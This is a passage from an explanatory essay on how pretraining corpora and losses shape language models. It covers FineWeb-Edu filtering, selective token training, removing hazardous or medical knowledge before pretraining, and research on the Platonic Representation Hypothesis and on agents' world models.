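| Step | Tokens left |
| --- | --- |
| Extract the main text, block adult sites, keep English pages, apply basic quality rules | 36 trillion |
| Remove near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Apply further rules about punctuation, repetition and line length | 15 trillion (FineWeb) |
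| Keep only pages with a high educational score | 1.3 trillion (FineWeb-Edu) |

To find near-duplicates, a program breaks each page into runs of five words and computes 112 numbers, called hashes, from them. It arranges these in 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight hashes match in at least one group. If the pages share a fraction s of their runs, each hash matches with probability s, so the program treats them as duplicates with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. This is about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% for three-quarters and over 99.9% for nine-tenths.

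Removing duplicates from the training data makes each distinct page count once in the loss, rather than once for every copy on the web. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the web snapshots, working back from the newest, which left 4 trillion tokens. Models trained on this text were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. To find out why, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text they had removed from it. The model trained on the removed text performed better. A page from 2013 was kept only if nothing like it appeared in a later snapshot, and the kept pages included more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

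The builders removed duplicates only within each snapshot. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in the corpus dozens of times, which gives long-lived pages more weight. This worked better than counting each page once, but neither weighting is the obvious default.

### What FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours

Before building FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues chose rules for filtering out low-quality pages by training small models and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks. One rule removed pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. Three such rules together removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The rules would probably also remove some poems and tables. C4, an older corpus, excludes every page containing a curly bracket, and therefore a lot of computer code.

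FineWeb-Edu's builders had the language model Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for how useful they would be for teaching at primary and grade-school level. They chose that level so that the model would be less likely to give high scores to very technical pages, such as research abstracts. They then trained a small classifier to predict the scores, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3. This removed 91% of the text. A threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

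Penedo and colleagues compared two models with 1.71 billion parameters, one trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and the other on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions (37% versus 33%), and on ARC, a set of school science questions (57% versus 46%). They also measured how well models trained on the two corpora predicted other kinds of text. The last column gives these models' perplexities converted to approximate bits.

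| Text to predict | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu | Change in loss per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers (arXiv) | 32.3 | 23.4 | −0.47 bits |
| Wikipedia on mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | −0.36 bits |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 5.6 | 5.2 | −0.10 bits |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | +0.12 bits |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | +0.33 bits |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | +0.48 bits |
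| Tweets, white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | +0.97 bits |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | +1.22 bits |

The researchers kept test text that also appeared in training because they wanted to measure how well each corpus covers each domain. The filter made the model better at school subjects and worse at conversation and popular culture. Predictions worsened most for tweets in African American English, which the models already predicted worst, even though the prompt mentions only educational value and not dialect.

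A prompt like this can influence many later models. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists its model's training data, which includes FineWeb-Edu and FineMath, whose classifier scores pages for clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions. Discarding nine-tenths of the text is not unusual either. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) reports experiments that train on 10% of pools drawn from a collection of over 20 trillion tokens.

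### Mixing proportions and tokenisation

Developers usually combine several collections in fixed proportions. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained a general model on 80 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematical web pages in the ratio 6:3:1. They needed 48 billion of the 627 billion tokens in SlimPajama, the web collection, or about 8%, and 8 billion of the roughly 14 billion in the mathematical collection, or 57%. A sentence from the mathematical pages was therefore about seven times as likely to enter training as one from the web collection.

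Tokenisation can unintentionally change such a mix. The total loss on a text doesn't depend on how a tokeniser splits it, but developers set their proportions and budgets in tokens. Suppose a tokeniser needs twice as many tokens for a Finnish sentence as for its English translation. If each language gets half the token budget, the model trains on half as many Finnish sentences as English ones, and each training window holds half as much Finnish text. The choice of tokens also affects how hard a pattern is to learn, as with the planetary orbits.

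### Training on selected tokens

Lin and colleagues also changed the loss function. They continued training a small model, TinyLlama, on mathematical web pages and tracked its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens. Only 26% of these tokens became much easier to predict. Another 51% were easy from the start, 11% stayed hard, and 12% became harder.

They then trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of mathematical text, some of it curated by hand and some generated by GPT models. For each token in the larger corpus, they computed the excess loss, which is the training model's loss minus the reference model's. If q is the probability that the training model gives to the token and r the reference model's, the excess loss is log(r/q). The researchers ranked the tokens in each batch by excess loss and trained only on the top 60% for TinyLlama, or 70% for the larger Mistral 7B. The network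 still reads the other tokens as context. With invented numbers:

| Next token | Reference model's probability | Training model's probability | Excess loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A predictable comma | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| A random username | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 bits |
| The next step in a calculation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 bits |
| A slang word | 0.01 | 0.08 | −3 bits |

Only the calculation would clearly be selected for training. The slang word would clearly be skipped, even if it follows this context 20% of the time and ordinary training would have raised its probability towards 20%. Because the selection depends on which token came next, it changes the probabilities the network is trained to reach, as well as how much weight each context gets. The selective loss is therefore not strictly proper for the corpus, and what the network learns depends partly on the reference model.

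Compared with ordinary training on the same pages, selection raised TinyLlama's average score on nine mathematical and scientific tests from 21.6% to 38.1%, and Mistral's from 55.8% to 66.2%. Scores on MMLU's science questions rose by only about two points. In the general domain, with a reference model trained on instruction data, scores improved by an average of 6.8% across 15 benchmarks.

Some of the gain could come from skipping noise, and some from favouring what the reference data contain. Another of their experiments helps separate these effects. They trained the reference model on the same web pages as the main model and selected tokens by its loss and its uncertainty. The average score on six of the mathematical tests rose from 21.5% to at most 24.8%, whereas it had reached 44.1% with the curated reference model. The rules for scoring tokens differed, so the comparison is rough, but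 most of the benefit seems to come from the reference data. Lin and colleagues also report that lowering the loss on the unselected tokens hurt mathematical performance, and they conclude that a model needn't reduce its loss on every token to improve.

Later methods choose different tokens. *ESLM* (2025) argues that reference models are expensive to train and may not generalise well, so it focuses on "high-risk" tokens instead, to emphasise rare and ambiguous text. Lin and colleagues' method would skip such text whenever the reference model predicted it equally badly. *ssToken* (2025) applies token selection to fine-tuning and also argues for something more flexible than a fixed reference model.

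### Removing a subject before pretraining

If the corpus sets a model's priorities, removing a subject from it should leave a gap that later training can't easily fill. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a hazardous area of biology by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, some on the full corpus and some on filtered versions. The stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list, 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining.

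The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original questions, so they also used 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, and a version that scored each answer without showing the options. On the version without options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

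The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models that had learned the subject and then been trained to suppress it. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid some of that suppression, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject. The filtered models could still use the knowledge when a passage containing it was in the prompt, so filtering had not damaged their ability to read about the subject.

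Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from FineWeb-Edu and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the input but were left out of the loss, and in another, a placeholder replaced them. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models grew, even though larger models learn rarer things and might have recovered some of the missing capability. Scores on other subjects, including biology, did not noticeably fall.

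This limits the reply that a ranking of facts stops mattering once a network has enough capacity. More capacity helps a network learn facts with a small weight, but if a developer has set the weight close to zero, a larger network mostly gets better at everything else. The developer has to remove the data thoroughly, however. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents. They also tested only small models and used medicine as a stand-in for more dangerous subjects.

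### Rewriting claims as observations

LawZero's contextualisation changes the data for a different reason, which is to stop a model from treating a common claim as a true one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose sorting every record into one of two forms. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results get a factual form. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time and place. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a factual statement, while a forecast of global warming would be recorded as something a named source said. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the purpose as turning every piece of data into an observation.

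Whether the claim itself is true then becomes a hidden variable for the model to infer. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before × P(source writes it | true) / P(source writes it | false)

If a group would post that the Earth is flat whether or not it was, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million of its posts don't change the odds that the Earth is flat. Contextualisation could therefore reduce the effect of repetition without developers having to delete the false pages.

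LawZero acknowledges that its model would have a new training target as well as a new dataset. The model would estimate the probability that a statement is true, instead of predicting the next token. As in likelihood training, the objective measures the fit to a fixed dataset and gives no reward for the consequences of an answer. The probabilities also depend on a prior, and someone has to decide which records count as direct measurements. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualisation but no finished algorithm, so there are no results yet to show how well it would work on a web-sized corpus.

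### Whether the priorities belong to the loss or the data

Filtering, mixing and removing duplicates don't change the form of the log loss, so a defender of neutrality can correctly say that the loss is still neutral and that builders put their priorities into the data. This isn't true of selective token training, which changes the loss itself. But the distinction matters little in practice, because weighting the loss and changing the data can train the same network. A pharmacist using a model without medical knowledge has the same problem whether its builders changed the loss or the data.

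It is hard to defend the claim that an unfiltered corpus would be neutral until builders altered it, because developers must first decide what counts as unfiltered. They can count every copy of a page, one copy per snapshot or one copy overall, and the 2013 snapshot shows that these choices produce different models. Even a developer who deletes nothing accepts the weights set by website owners and the crawler's schedule.

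A better defence is that much filtering improves a model for nearly every purpose, because it removes text that hardly anyone needs, such as navigation menus and lists of keywords. The early steps in FineWeb seem to do this, but the educational filter made the model worse at predicting most kinds of informal text. Penedo and colleagues also judged their filters by academic benchmarks, and acknowledge that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

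Builders have only loose control over these priorities, which somewhat supports the neutral view. The educational prompt targeted grade-school material to avoid favouring research papers, yet research papers were among the texts whose prediction improved most. A model that learns from school explanations of physics apparently learns a good deal that also helps it predict physicists' writing.

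## Whether different objectives and data lead to the same representations

Applying FineWeb-Edu's filter and removing medical text both changed what a model learned. As they improve, models trained on different data or with different objectives might still come to represent the world in the same way. If prediction is neutral, they should, because they are all learning about one world. If the corpus and the loss act as an implicit goal, models should differ where their data differ. Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, because models could also agree if they shared a goal.

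### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows cast by the same world.

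Researchers compare two networks by which inputs each treats as similar, because each network has its own dimensions and their activations can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten nearest pictures according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. If the two lists for a lighthouse have two pairs in common, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all pairs, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

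The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Vision models that did well on more tasks also resembled one another more. Huh and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of tasks, since fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also argue that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, and that networks tend towards simple solutions.

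"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that representations converge in an idealised world where events happen one after another and each sensor records every event in its own way. A contrastive learner learns to tell observations that occurred close together from random pairs. Its best solution makes the dot product of two embeddings equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often the two observations occur together than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, neither shared with another event, then two events appear together equally often in both records. A learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only captions therefore end up with the same dot products.

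The proof fails if captions leave things out. Suppose a man waits at a bus stop in the rain one day and in the sun the next, and the caption both times is "a man at a bus stop". Only the pictures distinguish the two events. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and add that no picture conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their tests, more detailed captions raised the alignment.

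"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that the highest alignment score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and it leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Convergence is expected only among systems trained for many tasks, since a system with one narrow job may do better with a shortcut.

### Corrections for model size

Larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* with several measures, including centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is a global measure because it compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, whereas neighbour overlap is a local one. For two unrelated networks, the CKA expected by chance grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, and some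 of the networks had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. A 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers, any of which could match well by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times and found the score T that only 5% of the results exceeded. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

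(S − T) / (1 − T)

where S is the original score, or zero if S is below T. With invented numbers:

| | Original score S | Shuffled threshold T | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The original similarity score rises with size, but the corrected score falls. On real models, the correction cut the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but left the correlation for neighbour overlap near 0.85. Items that were neighbours in one model tended to be neighbours in the others, but the distances between them did not match. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods, which they called the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

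Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real global trend. The layer with the highest chance score sets the threshold, and it may not be the layer where the two models match best. Among three sizes of LLaMA-1, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four model families they tested.

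They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right given how fragile the trends are. In the BLOOMZ family, normalising the middle-layer activations differently changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. It also changed the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92, so the local trend is fragile too.

### Agreement on categories and disagreement on details

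With 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1% of the collection, so an item may count as near only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore searched much larger collections. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. This is still thousands of times the chance level, but two models of the same kind, such as two language models, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable.

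The models' representations match on broad categories but differ on details. In one illustration, the nearest picture to a photograph of a car shows a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes the same model of car, regardless of pose. One would expect this difference if the training data determined which details the models represent, because captions often name a car but seldom describe the angle of the photograph.

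A defender of neutrality could answer that a caption contains less information than a photograph, so even a neutral learner would form different representations from the two. Koepke and colleagues tested this by generating captions of up to 500 words. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the captions reached about 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On a measure that compares the full ranking of distances, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions therefore explains part of the gap, though even 500 words leave out much of a photograph.

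The researchers also checked whether stronger language models still align better with vision models. Across 55 language models, the recent ones did not continue the 2024 trend when they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to next-token prediction.

Shi and colleagues measured how quickly overlap falls as the collection grows for three kinds of pair. These figures convert their median slopes into the effect of doubling the number of pictures:

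| Pair of models | Change in overlap of the ten nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- |
| Same language model, trained twice from different random starting points | About −1% |
| Two vision models | About −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | About −33% |
| Two unrelated models (chance) | −50% |

The models became less alike in detail as their training differed more. Vision and language models differ in both data and objective, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

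To isolate the objective, Shi and colleagues analysed an artificial world of 256 items and two contrastive learners with different losses. With enough data, both learners put all the distances in the same order. But if one learner gives a pair of items the squared distance D, the other gives it

2 (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting of the training. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The second learner compresses long distances, which doesn't change anyone's nearest neighbours. In simulations, the learners agreed on the order of distances among eight test items in none of 96 runs with up to 2²⁸ examples, and in 94 of 96 with 2³⁴, about 17 billion.

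Shi and colleagues looked for a curve that would convert distances between real vision and language models, and it explained almost nothing more than a straight line did. The objective alone can change distances without changing which things are related, but real vision and language models differ by more than that.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that agreement on relations extends to the global scale. The researchers drew the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items in each model, and found that the number of links two models shared increased with model size, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. But such a network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the shared links, so the result mostly repeats the finding of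 local agreement. The paper's second finding is more secure. When the researchers also required the models to agree on the length of each link, so that a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their earlier values, and the increase with model size became weaker.

Low similarity between two models' activation distances doesn't prove that the models represent different facts. If a network doubles the size of a feature in its activations and halves the weight applied to it, its predictions stay the same but the distances change. Shi and colleagues show that two runs of the same linear autoencoder can end up with different distances for this reason, unless something in the training, such as a penalty on large weights, fixes the scale.

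### Why agreement would not show neutrality

Even if the models did agree closely, they might do so because people made all of their training data. The photographs and captions on Wikipedia come from people who chose what was worth recording, and the text and pictures used for pretraining come largely from the same internet. Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement on categories unsurprising for this reason. A shared architecture could also contribute, since the vision and language models in the corrected comparisons were all transformers. Huh and colleagues themselves warn that researchers tend to build systems that resemble people and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

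It is also unclear what the models' representations would be converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' embeddings align, but argues that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution isn't a representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly finds no consensus on what the shared object would be. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that statistical similarity can't settle what a representation is about. For example, an activation that responds to dogs, and to foxes at dusk, could stand for dogs with some mistakes or for a wider category that includes both, and finding it in two networks wouldn't show which. The paper suggests looking at the tasks a system uses its representations for.

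Another objection comes from physics. Wentworth's example of a natural abstraction is a gas, whose pressure, temperature and volume seem to summarise it for any observer. To derive such a summary from the motion of molecules, a physicist has to decide which arrangements of molecules count as the same, a step called coarse-graining. The entropy of a group of arrangements is

S = k log W

where k is a constant and W is the number of arrangements in the group, so the entropy depends on the grouping.

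A partition divides a box, with N molecules of gas on each side at the same temperature and pressure. The two gases differ in a property that only one of two observers can detect. When someone removes the partition, the observer who can't tell the gases apart calculates no change in entropy. The other calculates an increase of 2Nk log 2, because each molecule now has twice as much room. Each is right about every experiment they can perform. With a membrane that lets only one gas through, the second observer could have used the mixing to do work, but the first would not know this was possible.

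If the standard example of a natural summary involves a choice by the observer, then agreement between networks may show only that the people who built the cameras and wrote the captions made similar choices. Adding broader data, such as data from satellites and medical scanners, wouldn't remove the problem, because people also designed those instruments and decided where to point them.

This argument is sound but limited, because the choice of how to group molecules isn't arbitrary. Future pressure and temperature can be predicted from their present values, but most groupings give quantities that can't be predicted this way. Once an observer has decided which differences count, the entropy is a matter of fact. Wentworth already accepts that abstractions depend on what an observer can detect. What a language model can detect depends on what its writers noticed and recorded. Observers with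 similar instruments may therefore converge, but the physics example doesn't support the idea that observers would converge whatever their instruments.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that anyone who can observe its choices can reconstruct that model. This counts against treating goals as a source of bias, as both sides have done so far.

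The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions by a fixed rule that depends on the goal and on what has happened so far. Goals can be sequences of steps, such as "reach the engineer, then sound the alarm", and can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or alert the engineer". The depth n is the greatest number of steps in a goal. The competence condition is that, for every goal up to depth n,

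chance that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × chance that the best possible agent succeeds

where δ is the maximum failure rate. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned, what its internal structure is or whether it has consistent preferences.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and observing which one it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must press the button 100 times, returning to the starting state after each attempt, and must commit in advance to either the door opening at most r times or the door opening more than r times. The agent can't change the door's odds of opening, so its best strategy is to pick the likelier outcome. It picks "more than r" when r is low and switches to "at most r" around r = 70. An observer who knows nothing about the door can infer from the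 switch that it opens about 70% of the time.

The probabilities can still be estimated fairly accurately from an imperfect agent's choices. If δ is 0.5, the agent may pick the less likely outcome only when its chance is at least one in three, so the agent must switch somewhere between r = 68 and r = 72. For small δ and large n, the error in the reconstructed probabilities scales as δ/√n + 1/n. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for long enough sequences.

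Richens and colleagues also tested the method on trained agents that did not meet the competence condition, because they succeeded on average but were not guaranteed to succeed at each goal. The reconstructed model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Rare events are an exception. If the door opened once in 10,000 attempts, an agent could bet that it would stay shut for 100 attempts and almost always be right, without knowing whether the true chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Any agent that is imperfect or pursues goals of limited depth can therefore fail to learn some unlikely transitions. Log loss has a similar weakness with rare events.

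Richens and colleagues prove, by contrast, that an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Next-token prediction also looks one step ahead, but the result doesn't directly apply to it, because a language model outputs the probabilities themselves, whereas the agent in their proof outputs only an action.

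The theorem supports the view that general competence comes from having to meet many goals, whereas the neutral view holds that pretraining produces general models because it has no goal. An agent with one goal can rely on a shortcut, but an agent that has to succeed at thousands of different goals needs the rules that govern all of them. Two such agents in the same environment must have similar models even if their goals differ. Huh and colleagues' argument about tasks has the same form, and they describe language modelling as training on many tasks at once. On this reading, naming the murderer, placing a line break and completing a dosage instruction are all small goals. Their variety pushes a network towards a general model, and the corpus determines how much each one counts.

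The theorem supports this explanation only in part. It shows that broad competence requires a world model, not that training on many goals produces one. It also concerns information that an observer can extract from an agent's choices, so it doesn't show that the network's activations contain the kind of representation Li and colleagues look for. Finally, the theorem takes the list of states as given. In the example, someone has already decided that the door is either open or closed and that its colour doesn't matter, which is the same step as coarse-graining a gas. Broadly capable agents must therefore agree on how a given set of states changes, but the theorem doesn't show that they would divide the world into the same states.
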